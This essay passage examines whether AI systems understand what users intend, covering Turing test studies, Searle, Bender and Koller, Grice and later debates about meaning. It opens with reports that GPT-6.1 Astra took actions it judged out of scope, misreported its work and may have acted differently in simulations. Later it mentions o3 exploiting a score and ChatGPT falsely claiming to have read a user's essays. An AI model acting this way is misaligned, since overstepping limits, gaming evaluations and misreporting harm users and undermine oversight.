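A more recent case concerns limits that the user has set. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope. It also fell short in how it reported its work to users. *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* (Digital Trends) reports that the model could continue a task without asking for permission, but that it stopped before finishing the work less often than before.

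Someone who asks an agent to free up disk space wants it to keep going if the first few deletions aren't enough, but doesn't want it to start deleting files from a colleague's shared folder. Training an agent to push through obstacles may make it better at persisting but worse at respecting that limit. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the right balance was hard to find.

The public accounts don't show whether GPT-6.1 Astra failed to recognise the limits or recognised them and went ahead. They are all based on the Wall Street Journal's report. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* points out that this report doesn't name the two safety evaluations on which the model did worse than its predecessor. The case is evidence that a more capable agent can follow its instructions less reliably, but weak evidence about what the model understood.

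The UK's AI Security Institute tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulations with OpenAI's usual safeguards switched off. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the institute found that the model sometimes reasoned that an action was outside the permitted scope and took it anyway. Its reasons included that the action was harmless and that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The second reason depends on a very literal reading of the instruction, since people who set limits rarely list everything they rule out. The institute cautions that the model may have behaved differently because it realised it was in a simulation.

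## Is good performance enough for understanding?

Most users would be satisfied with an agent that never deleted a file they would have missed, whatever went on inside it. Philosophers have argued since 1950 about whether such performance is enough for understanding. The answer matters in practice because nobody can test an agent on every request. Good results are more likely to continue on new kinds of requests if understanding produced them.

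### Conversation as the test

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and has to decide which is the person. Turing chose questions and answers because they can cover almost any field of human activity. His sample questions include a sum, a chess problem and a request for a sonnet.

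In Turing's imitation game, the machine has to seem human, which isn't the same as being right. "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" includes a sample dialogue in which the respondent is asked to add 34957 and 70764 and, after about 30 seconds, answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Whether or not Turing intended the error, a machine that gave the right answer at once would be easier to identify as a machine.

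A planner that returns only sequences of actions can't take the test, so the test automatically ranks conversational systems above formal ones. People's impressions also favor systems that talk. According to *AI and its consequences for the written word*, a talking chatbot gives people the feeling that someone is on the other side, which a computer printing thousands of correct decimals rarely does. Even ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that followed simple hand-written rules, led people to credit it with human qualities, which researchers call the ELIZA effect.

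In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the test with 284 people. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes. Some models received only a minimal prompt, which gave them background information and told them to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also told to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. A later study allowed 15 minutes.

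| System | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes (%) | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73 | – |
| GPT-5 with the persona | – | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 405B with the persona | 56 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, minimal prompt | 38 | – |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 36 | – |
| ELIZA | 23 | 17 |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 21 | – |

A machine that interrogators couldn't tell from a person would score 50%, so the models with a persona passed. Many interrogators who judged ELIZA to be human did so because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI, so the ELIZA effect may not explain its 23% score. Interrogators mostly made small talk, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. Jones and Bergen suggest that the game measures how humanlike a system seems rather than its intelligence.

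The scores with the minimal prompt are better evidence of how well the models understood intent. GPT-4.5 was given the goal but reached it only half as often without the persona. Jones and Bergen conclude that even strong models could not easily infer which behaviour would seem human, which their instructions left unstated.

A newer model did better when it was asked to spell out how to imitate a person. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, described their Finnish-language test to a model and had it write the imitator's prompt. The prompt recommended small hesitations and everyday expressions, and warned against lists and constant friendly validation. ChatGPT 5.2 then played 36 games with this prompt and an added instruction to match the length of the human's answer. Judges were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. They took colloquial Finnish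 as a sign of a human author in 23 assessments, only two of which were correct. The judges clearly didn't find it easy to pick the human, though 36 games are too few to rule out that they can do so 60% of the time.

AI systems have failed other versions of the Turing test. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot, 2025) set no time limit, and only one participant mistook the model for the human. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which used spoken dialogue, judges were right 73% of the time. Even a clear pass would be weak evidence that a system understands what users want, because the interrogators don't want the machine to do anything for them.

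### A machine that looks everything up

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could pass a conversation test by using a stored table. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of a certain length in advance. At each turn the machine finds an entry that begins with the conversation so far and copies out the next line. Block argued that this machine would have no intelligence, however well it conversed, and that whether a system is intelligent therefore depends partly on how it produces its answers.

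Nobody could build a lookup table of every sensible conversation. If people could make 1,000 different sensible remarks at each turn, ten turns would allow 10³⁰ conversations. A real system that copes with unfamiliar conversations therefore can't be looking them up whole. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a more modest sceptical view, that language models rely on a mixture of memorised text and shallow statistical patterns. A model's ability to cope with new conversations doesn't rule out this view so easily.

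For a narrow formal task, though, the lookup table may be small. Addition that wraps round after 113 numbers, as hours do after 12, has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. A table that paired a few thousand Lean statements with valid proofs would pass the kernel's check every time. Success on familiar problems is therefore weaker evidence of understanding in a narrow system than in one that faces open-ended requests.

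In both cases, any grasp of intent belongs to the people who filled in the table.

### Searle's Chinese Room

Block's objection leaves open the possibility that a better program would understand, but John Searle (1980) argued that no program could be enough for understanding. In his Chinese Room thought experiment, he imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching them. He knows no Chinese and could not even tell it from Japanese or meaningless squiggles, but the rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's.

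The argument has four premises:

1. A computer program is a set of rules for handling symbols by their form alone.
2. A person who knows no Chinese could follow the rules of any program that answers questions in Chinese.
3. That person would not understand Chinese as a result.
4. A computer running the same program has nothing relevant to understanding that the person lacks.

If these premises are all true, running a program can't by itself produce understanding. Searle was attacking what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. He contrasted it with weak AI, the view that computers only simulate thought, though perhaps usefully (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Chinese Room Argument*). So his argument gives no reason to expect a program to perform badly, for example by deleting the wrong files.

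Supporters of the systems reply agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but say that the whole system, which includes him, the rules and the paper, may understand it. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He still wouldn't understand Chinese, even though "there isn't anything in the system that isn't in him" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Searle adds that if processing information were enough for a mind, his stomach might have one, since we could describe digestion as information processing.

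A defender of the systems reply can deny that the man would know about everything his memorised rules produced. The scale of the task also makes it hard to trust our intuitions about him. A language model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 200 billion arithmetic steps for each token (a word or part of one). At one step a second, the man would take more than 6,000 years to produce a single token. It isn't obvious what would be going on in someone who could do this, even if speed is irrelevant, as Searle could say.

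According to the robot reply, the symbols lack meaning because nothing connects them to the world. If the program controlled a robot with cameras and arms, its symbol for salt would be connected in some way to real salt. Searle answers that the camera's signals would reach the man as more symbols, and the symbols he sent back could move the robot's arm without his knowing that the robot had an arm.

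If Searle is right, his conclusion applies to a theorem prover as much as to a chatbot. The man in Searle's room could follow the rules of a proof system and produce a valid proof about polynomials without knowing what a polynomial is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes the argument's target as functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of its causal role, not the material it's made of. Both kinds of system are programs, so the argument can't show that either understands a user better. Refuting the argument also wouldn't show that either system understands anything.

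### Does understanding require consciousness?

Searle ties understanding to consciousness. The man in the room can tell that he doesn't understand Chinese, and this seems to differ from reading English partly in what he experiences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who reject this link might hold that a program could understand without being conscious, and that a robot could be conscious without understanding language. They can point out that the feeling of understanding is unreliable. If you ask a colleague to delete the old documents, you may both feel that you understood each other, even though you mean five years old and she thinks you mean one.

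Your colleague in that example is conscious and still misread you. So even if the dispute were settled and only conscious beings could understand anything, we would still need another way to tell which of them had understood a particular request better.

Van Dijk and colleagues try to avoid the dispute, drawing on philosophers including Daniel Dennett and Richard Rorty. They argue that we credit other people with understanding because it lets us predict what they will do without knowing how their brains work in detail. We should therefore ask when it would be reasonable to treat a language model the same way. Crediting a classical planner with understanding adds little, since we can already predict its plan from the goal that somebody wrote in symbols. It is often useful to assume that a chat assistant understands, but the assumption can fail where it would hold for a person. GPT-4o, for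 example, explained a rhyme scheme and then wrote lines that didn't rhyme.

### Can a system learn meaning from text alone?

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a narrower argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus that is very good at spotting patterns taps the cable and listens for a long time, then cuts it and starts answering one of the speakers. It manages small talk well, and when she describes a coconut catapult she has built, it can send back something encouraging. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

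Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning, because meaning connects words to something outside language, including what speakers intend. Early chatbots made mistakes that seemed to fit this. In *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models*, Leivada, Dentella and Murphy (2023) tested ChatGPT with a sentence about a child eating breakfast with dirty socks, and it took the socks to be part of the breakfast. But a mistake by a chatbot from 2023 is weak evidence about current ones. Language models have also read much more about bears than the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment had.

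Gubelmann thinks words get their meaning from how a community uses them, and text records this use. He denies that they also need a separate link to things outside language. Gvoždiak sets this view against the octopus argument and others like it.

There is also evidence that a system can learn about something it has never encountered. Beckmann and Queloz describe Othello-GPT, a small language model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It was never given the board or the rules, but it produced legal moves even in games whose openings were missing from its training data. Working out legal moves from a list of earlier moves is hard, because one move can change the colour of many discs. Probes recovered the state of every square from the model's internal activity almost perfectly. When researchers altered this internal record of the board, the model chose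 moves that were legal only on the altered board.

Othello is a favourable case, however, because it has 64 squares and fixed rules, so a complete list of moves determines the whole position. However well a system has learned from text, it can't tell from the words "Delete old documents" which files have a backup.

Many current systems also learn from more than text. Some provers learn from whether Lean accepts their proofs, and some coding models learn from what happens when their programs run. This gives them contact with the things their formal symbols describe. Preference training gives chat assistants some contact with people's reactions, though raters usually react to the words of an answer rather than to the consequences of following it, such as losing a file.

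Unlike Searle's argument, the octopus argument can therefore favour one system over another, but which one depends on the subject. A prover may have better contact with formal objects, and a chat assistant may have better contact with what people like. By this argument, training a system on what users say after their files are deleted would give it a better grasp of "delete".

### Understanding as an ability

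Other accounts treat understanding as a set of abilities that a system can have to varying degrees. Beckmann and Queloz draw on a philosophical tradition that equates understanding with seeing how things are connected, which lets people deal with new situations and predict what would happen if something were different. *Understanding Is a Process* likewise recommends testing a system's successes and failures along several dimensions. The relevant abilities include explaining something, applying it, extending it to new cases and correcting mistakes about it. Even people can have some of these abilities without others. For example, a mechanic may be able to repair an engine but not explain how it works.

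A narrow formal system can understand one thing well on accounts like these. Beckmann and Queloz's best example is a tiny network that learned the wrap-around addition described above, in which 55 + 71 gives 13 because you subtract 113 from 126. Its training included only some of the sums, and at first it memorised those and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%.

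The researchers who trained the network examined its internal workings and found that it had learned to treat numbers as rotations. Imagine a dial with 113 positions, where adding a number means turning the dial by that many steps. After 113 steps you are back where you started, so the answer wraps round by itself. The network combines the two angles with a standard formula from trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

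It then gives each possible answer c a score:

score(c) = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

Here a and b are the numbers to add, and each k is a speed at which a dial turns. The cosine has its highest value, 1, after any whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the top score at every speed. One dial isn't precise enough, because nearby answers score almost as well. The network used five. The table shows how even two would help, with speeds chosen for illustration:

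| Possible answer to 55 + 71 | Score at speed 1 | Score at speed 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.441 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.584 |

The slow dial barely separates 13 from 14, and the fast dial barely separates 13 from 30, but only 13 scores well on both.

Beckmann and Queloz argue that this network meets the main conditions that philosophers set for explanatory understanding, because it replaced a list of facts with the principle behind them. One might object that a pocket calculator also applies a rule to every sum, but they could answer that the network found its rule from examples, while engineers built in the calculator's. However, the network moved from memorising to calculating with a simple rule only when the researchers who trained it penalised it for large internal weights.

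The network can apply its rule to new sums but can't explain it, and it has no information about why anyone wants the answer. If someone used it to add charges of 55 and 71 on a bill, it would output 13, because it adds modulo 113. A formal system can understand an operation very well yet be unable to detect that the user needs a different one. CLIPS is a better example of a narrow grasp of intent, though it can choose only among goals that programmers have listed.

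### Looking for understanding inside

An account of understanding based on abilities still has to judge those abilities by performance, and a system may pass every test so far and fail the next. Beckmann and Queloz therefore look at the mechanisms that produce the performance, and distinguish three levels of understanding. At the first, a model has a single internal representation for many descriptions of the same thing. At the second, it connects these representations into facts and keeps them up to date, as Othello-GPT does with its board. At the third, it has a compact mechanism for a general principle, like the rotating dials.

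Their example of the first level suggests they want evidence that a pattern of activity inside the model responds to many descriptions of one thing, is specific to that thing and affects what the model does. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet that appeared whenever the input concerned the Golden Gate Bridge, whether through text in different languages, indirect descriptions or pictures. Its strongest activity occurred only for that bridge. When the researchers forced the pattern to ten times its usual maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by claiming to be the bridge.

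A large model also has many cruder mechanisms alongside the good ones. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" and argue that even wide success can't show which mechanisms produced it. In one case, researchers found a circuit that handled the logic of a syllogism correctly, but other mechanisms overrode it when the premises sounded absurd. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruit.

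Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that people use shortcuts too, but think people are better at overriding them. Whether a shortcut is a fault also depends on the task. In a proof, the plausibility of a premise should not affect the judgment of whether the conclusion follows. But a hearer who takes "This soup needs salt" as a request relies on what people at dinner plausibly want. The mechanism that caused the error in the syllogism might help a system interpret requests, so a system that reasoned without it wouldn't necessarily understand people better.

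### What would count as a better grasp of intent?

Suppose that a chat assistant and a system that returns only file commands both receive the request to delete old documents. The accounts differ on what would show that one had understood the user better:

| Account | Evidence that one system understood better |
|---|---|
| Turing's test | Its messages are harder to tell from a person's, which the command system can't even attempt |
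| Block | Nothing in the output alone, without some knowledge of how the system produced it |
| Searle | No fact about its program or its output |
| Bender and Koller | Its training connected words like "delete" and "backup" with real files and with what users wanted |
| Van Dijk and colleagues | Assuming that it knows what the user wants gives better predictions of what it will do |
| Understanding as ability | It spares the right files under new wordings and on unfamiliar disks, can give its reasons in some form, and adjusts when the user corrects it |
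| Beckmann and Queloz | It has an internal representation of the user's aim that stays the same across wordings, differs for other aims and changes which files it deletes when researchers alter it |

The last two rows are the most useful for comparison because researchers can test them on both kinds of system. Kwon's experiment with the birdhouse messages was a small step towards testing the last row, although it is unclear whether strengthening the signal worked through the wish itself. CLIPS would meet that row's condition almost by design, since its programmers made it calculate a probability for each goal and act on the result.

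The accounts can also lead to different judgments of the same pair of results. If the assistant explained perfectly why the thesis mattered and then deleted it, while the command system silently spared it, an interrogator in Turing's game would prefer the assistant. On an ability account, the assistant would do better at explaining and the command system at applying. Someone who had asked for the disk to be cleared would have good reason to give applying more weight, if the command system also spared the right files on the next disk.

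## Must a system have intentions of its own to recognise a user's?

A system that silently spares the right files tells the user nothing, and neither does CLIPS, the inverse planner that infers which gem a person wants from what they do and say, then fetches a key or opens a door. CLIPS gave the right gem a higher probability than the human participants did. This is a problem for the view that only something with intentions of its own can recognise other people's. Someone who holds that view could reply that CLIPS only calculates and that recognising an intention takes more. The dispute depends on what it is to mean something, and philosophers usually begin with Grice's account.

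### What it takes to mean something

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, contrasts spots that mean measles with three rings on a bus bell that mean the bus is full. If the spots mean measles, the patient has measles. But the conductor can ring three times by mistake, and the rings still mean that the bus is full, because he means something by them. Grice's analysis of this second kind of meaning has three parts. A speaker means something by an utterance, which may be a gesture, if she intends:

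1. the utterance to produce some effect in a hearer,
2. the hearer to recognise that she intends this, and
3. this recognition to help produce the effect.

The first clause isn't enough by itself. Someone who leaves another man's handkerchief at a murder scene wants the detective to suspect that man, but he hasn't told the detective anything, and his plan works only if the detective doesn't recognise his intention. The second clause excludes such hidden intentions.

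The third excludes cases in which the evidence is convincing by itself. If I show Mr X a photograph of his wife being too familiar with another man, he will draw the same conclusion as if he had found it by accident. If I draw a picture of the same scene, he has no reason to believe it unless he realises that I'm trying to inform him. Grice counts only the drawing as a case of meaning something.

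He treats requests the same way. To get a greedy man out of the room, I could throw a pound note out of the window or point to the door. Both might work, but only pointing relies on the man seeing what I want. Similarly, someone who types "Delete old documents" relies on the system to treat the words as a request. Someone who fills the disk to trigger an automatic clean-up might lose the same files without asking for anything.

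Grice also counts only the speaker's primary intention. If a host mentions that the last bus leaves in ten minutes, only so that this fact will prompt his guest to go home, he means that the bus leaves soon, not that the guest should go. What people mean is therefore narrower than what they want. A user might ask for disk space to be freed up because they want to install a video editor. They don't mean this by the request, but a helper who knew it could better judge how much to delete.

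The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* lists standard counterexamples to Grice's analysis of statements, on which a speaker intends to make the listener believe something. A pupil who tells an examiner the date of Waterloo doesn't intend to make him believe it, since the examiner already does. A station announcer may not care whether anyone believes her. Such cases are less of a problem for requests, because a person who asks for something usually wants to affect what the listener does.

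### The hearer's part

All three clauses describe the speaker. The hearer only has to recognise her intention, and according to *Saying, meaning, and implicating*, she has communicated successfully if he does. The clauses don't require him to mean anything himself. For example, a guest who silently passes the salt when asked has understood the request.

Grice doesn't explain what recognising an intention involves. Gvoždiak argues that theories like Grice's assume specifically human rationality and are poorly suited to language models. He prefers probabilistic theories, which a program can carry out, including the Rational Speech Acts model behind the pragmatic robot.

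A Gricean could still object that CLIPS never recognises what anyone means. Its formula calculates how probable the person's words and footsteps would be under each plan. The words "Can you get the red key?" are therefore evidence of a plan in much the way that spots are evidence of measles, and nothing in the formula represents that the speaker wants CLIPS to recognise their intention. The pragmatic robot comes a little closer to recognising meaning, because its design assumes that users choose their examples for the effect on a listener.

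The objection makes little practical difference for an ordinary request, where the person wants the red key and gets it. It could matter if someone walked towards the blue gem to mislead an observer, since CLIPS would treat the walk as honest evidence, as the detective does with the handkerchief. But a user who wants help rarely has a reason to mislead the system.

### The argument that language models' outputs mean nothing

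Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a language model's outputs have no literal meaning, however useful they are. They hold that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions and other attitudes, and that language models lack such attitudes.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous sentences. In one example, Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", believing that the object is an animal. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false. If they are right, her intention determines which kind of bat the sentence is about, even when her hearers have good reason to choose the other.

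They extend the point to all words, because sounds and marks mean nothing by themselves. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but can be about a car's trunk in British English, so it matters which variety the speaker intends to speak. These intentions needn't be conscious. It is enough that the speaker's thought explains her words.

They base their case for the second premise on how language models work. Software first splits text into frequent strings of characters, which often aren't units of meaning, and gives "bat" the same code whether it means the animal or the equipment. The same kind of network can process brain scans or protein data, so they doubt that it can register that its numbers stand for language. It is trained only to predict the next piece of text. When Sita explains how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she recalls facts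 about the subway, whereas a model has only statistics about strings.

The point about "bat" is weaker than it looks. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) explain that early systems gave each word one fixed set of numbers, while current models recalculate the numbers from the context. They cite strong evidence that the recalculated numbers distinguish a word's different senses. Othello-GPT's internal record of the board also shows that training a network to predict strings can lead it to represent what the strings are about.

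A thought experiment near the end of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's paper is harder to answer. Suppose another community wrote all the same sentences as we do, in the same patterns, but meant something very different by them. A model trained on their text would end up the same as one trained on ours, so it seems to respond to the patterns and not to what anyone means. This is convincing for a model trained only on text. But suppose developers also trained an agent on whether its commands did what users wanted. If "delete" meant "keep" in the other community, the agent would get different feedback there and would turn out differently.

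A model might be able to borrow the meanings of its words from people. Mandelkern and Linzen, whose view Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss, give the example of a student who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. If she repeats this, she can be talking about Peano, even though the claim is false and is all she has ever heard about him. The name refers to him because of how her community uses it, and models learn from the same community's texts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a speaker borrows a name only if she intends to use it as others do. They take an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which someone hears the name "Napoleon", gives it to a pet aardvark, and isn't talking about the emperor when using it.

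One account of why a model's output seems meaningful compares the output to a trail in the sand that an ant has accidentally left in the shape of a sentence. On this account, a reader naturally interprets the output by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. This gives the output "ersatz meaning", from which people can still learn truths.

### Does it follow that a model can't interpret a user?

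Hattiangadi and Schoubye also claim that language models can't interpret other people's communicative intentions. This doesn't follow from the conclusion that the models' outputs are meaningless. Someone might understand every word of a manual without ever writing a sentence, and a system that returned gibberish might still have identified what the user wanted.

They also don't derive the claim from the models' lack of intentions. They argue, as Bender and Koller do with their octopus thought experiment, that a model trained only on text has no information about what words refer to, so it can't interpret speakers who refer to those things. The claim therefore doesn't cover a system that gets this information another way, such as by opening files or looking at pictures.

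Their account of belief even allows for a machine that interprets people. They say a system has an implicit belief about certain things if it contains parts that correspond to them and whose properties vary with theirs. CLIPS has symbols for the doors, keys and gems in its puzzle, updates them when a door opens, and keeps a probability for each goal that rises and falls with the evidence, so it seems to come close to having implicit beliefs about what the person wants. They describe implicit intentions as connections between such internal states and behaviour. CLIPS has those too, though none of them is an intention to communicate.

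They could answer that programmers decided what CLIPS's symbols stand for. They make a similar point about the rules for "and", which an electrical circuit can follow without expressing any thought. CLIPS's calculations might equally describe another system with the same structure. But its symbols also guide what happens to the doors, so they are more than a structure that people could interpret in many ways.

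Kwon's probe results are weaker evidence that language models have implicit beliefs, but they are a reason not to settle the question by describing how models predict text.

### Meaningful words without a speaker's intention

Stone and Stojnić set out the puzzle as three claims that can't all be true:

- What chatbots say is meaningful.
- It can be meaningful only if chatbots have communicative intentions.
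- Chatbots don't have communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give up the first claim, and Stone and Stojnić give up the second. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever give up the third and hold that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent.

They want to keep the first claim partly because critics need it. When the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent, it said it was reading every word, and it praised lines she hadn't written. Critics can call these statements false only if they accept that the statements mean something.

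They also agree that chatbots probably lack communicative intentions. Training rewards a chatbot for producing text that raters would prefer, which is different from aiming to convey a particular thought to the current user. The ratings reflect the combined preferences of many people, not that user's state of mind.

Stone and Stojnić's main argument for giving up the second claim is based on people's slips of the tongue. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may accidentally say "Rats belong to the family Felidae". She has said something false, even though she never intended to use the word "rats". They conclude that which word a person has used depends on which item her language system selected and on that item's history among earlier speakers. The conventions of the language then give the word its meaning. A chatbot also selects words with such a history, so its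 words have their ordinary meaning. Likewise, a chess program makes real chess moves without intending to follow the rules.

This account is compatible with Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view of Sita, who presumably selected the word for the animal. Pronouns are more difficult, because many philosophers think that the speaker's intention determines whom "she" refers to. Stone and Stojnić reply with the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People hear "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, although they could easily guess that the speaker meant Thatcher. Stone and Stojnić take this as evidence that rules of language, not intentions, determine what pronouns refer to.

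On Stone and Stojnić's account, speakers' intentions do not determine what sentences mean, even when people use them. They accept this consequence and say that the dominant view is mistaken. People still mean things by what they say, but what a speaker means differs from what her words mean more often than Grice would allow. Much of the account depends on whether their theory of pronouns also works for other expressions whose meaning varies with context, such as "tall", and they defend most of that claim elsewhere.

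One of their examples also shows why the dispute has limited consequences for users. A doctor looks at his watch, points at Room 9 and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." His watch has stopped, and the patient he has in mind has swapped rooms. The nurse gives the drug to the wrong patient at the wrong time. She can fairly claim to have followed his instructions, and on their account she is right about what his words meant, but she has still missed what he wanted. A chatbot could likewise produce meaningful sentences and miss what its user wants.

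### Intentions as a way of predicting behaviour

Both papers are about what goes on inside a model. The philosopher Daniel Dennett starts instead from a system's behaviour. It is usually easier to predict what a chess computer will do by assuming that it wants to win, knows the rules and will choose a sensible move than by studying its circuits or its program. Dennett calls this approach the intentional stance. He holds that any system whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and in detail really has beliefs and desires, because being predictable in this way is all there is to having them.

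On this view, a model has intentions if attributing them to it helps us predict what it does, and its intentions are the ones that predict this best. Facts about how models process text therefore don't show that they lack intentions. Assuming that o3 wanted a high score would have predicted its exploits better than assuming that it wanted to write the fast program.

An obvious objection is that the view is too generous. Dennett allows us to take the intentional stance even towards a thermostat, and say that it closes its switch because it wants the room to be at 65 degrees and thinks it is colder. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggests a stricter standard, which he calls the unity condition. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many cues. No single chemical explanation covers all of this behaviour, but "it wants food" does,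 so we learn something from it that we don't learn from the chemistry. A thermostat fails this test because one simple mechanism explains everything it does.

CLIPS is a harder case. It fetches keys, unlocks doors and brings forks, and a description of the computer's circuits would not show what these actions have in common. A description of the program would, because CLIPS always chooses the action with the lowest expected cost of reaching the person's goal. Whether CLIPS passes depends on whether an explanation that refers to the person's goal counts as mechanical.

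### Is caring part of understanding?

People sometimes say "You don't understand what I want" to someone who seems to understand but doesn't care. The best argument that they are right is that requests are open-ended. A user who asks for old documents to be deleted has no complete list of exceptions for a helper to recognise. The helper has to keep asking what would serve the user's purpose, and one with no interest in the result will stop once it has done what the request literally says. Some of the agents in the test by Sirdeshmukh and Wetter acted without looking first. On this argument, a helper looks for unstated requirements because it shares the user's goal.

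The best argument on the other side comes from Grice. He held that recognising a speaker's intention gives the hearer a reason to act, rather than merely causing him to act. If someone blushed automatically whenever he recognised a certain grunt, the grunt wouldn't mean anything, because the hearer must be able to control the effect. The greedy man can therefore see that I want him to leave and still choose to stay. If caring were part of understanding, nobody could knowingly refuse a request. It would also be hard to explain confidence tricksters, who may work out a victim's unspoken wishes in great detail in order to exploit them.

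CLIPS's ability to infer what a person wants doesn't depend on whether it helps them. With a small change, a programmer could make it choose the action with the highest expected cost instead of the lowest. It would then obstruct the person as much as it could, but the probabilities it assigned to the person wanting the yellow gem or the blue one wouldn't change.

This supports treating care as something added to understanding. But the saboteur's success wouldn't last. CLIPS interprets people by assuming they expect cooperation, and people who noticed the sabotage would stop asking for keys or start to mislead it. Care also affects how much a system learns, at least when finding out more takes effort. CLIPS checks every goal on its list regardless of how it then uses the answer, whereas an agent operating a phone has to decide whether to open another settings page.

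"Caring" may also mean more than sharing a goal. CLIPS shares the person's goal in a thin sense, because it chooses actions that reduce the person's effort, but nothing goes badly for CLIPS if the person fails. If caring about a goal requires being worse off when it isn't met, CLIPS doesn't care about the goal it shares.

### Where an inverse planner fits

The positions classify CLIPS as follows. Some of the entries apply a view to a case that its authors didn't discuss.

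| Position | Does CLIPS mean anything by its actions? | Does it grasp what the person wants? |
|---|---|---|
| Grice | No, because it doesn't intend anyone to recognise an intention | Left open, since he analyses only the speaker's side |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | No | Possibly, if its symbols count as implicit beliefs |
| Stone and Stojnić | No, because opening a door isn't an expression in a language | Left open, since their theory is about what words mean |
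| Dennett | Probably not, because we can predict what it does without assuming that it wants to communicate | Yes, within its puzzles |
| Bennett's unity condition | Not addressed | Only if no single mechanical explanation covers its behaviour |
| Caring is part of understanding | Not addressed | Yes if sharing a goal is enough, no if something must be at stake for the system |
| Caring is something added | Not addressed | Yes, and so does the saboteur |

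Suppose programmers let CLIPS display the question "Do you want the yellow gem?" whenever it was unsure. Stone and Stojnić could say that the question had its ordinary meaning if the program had selected the words in the right way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that it had only whatever meaning the programmers had given it. Whichever view was right, the person would answer "yes", and CLIPS would raise the probability that the person wanted the yellow gem by the same amount.
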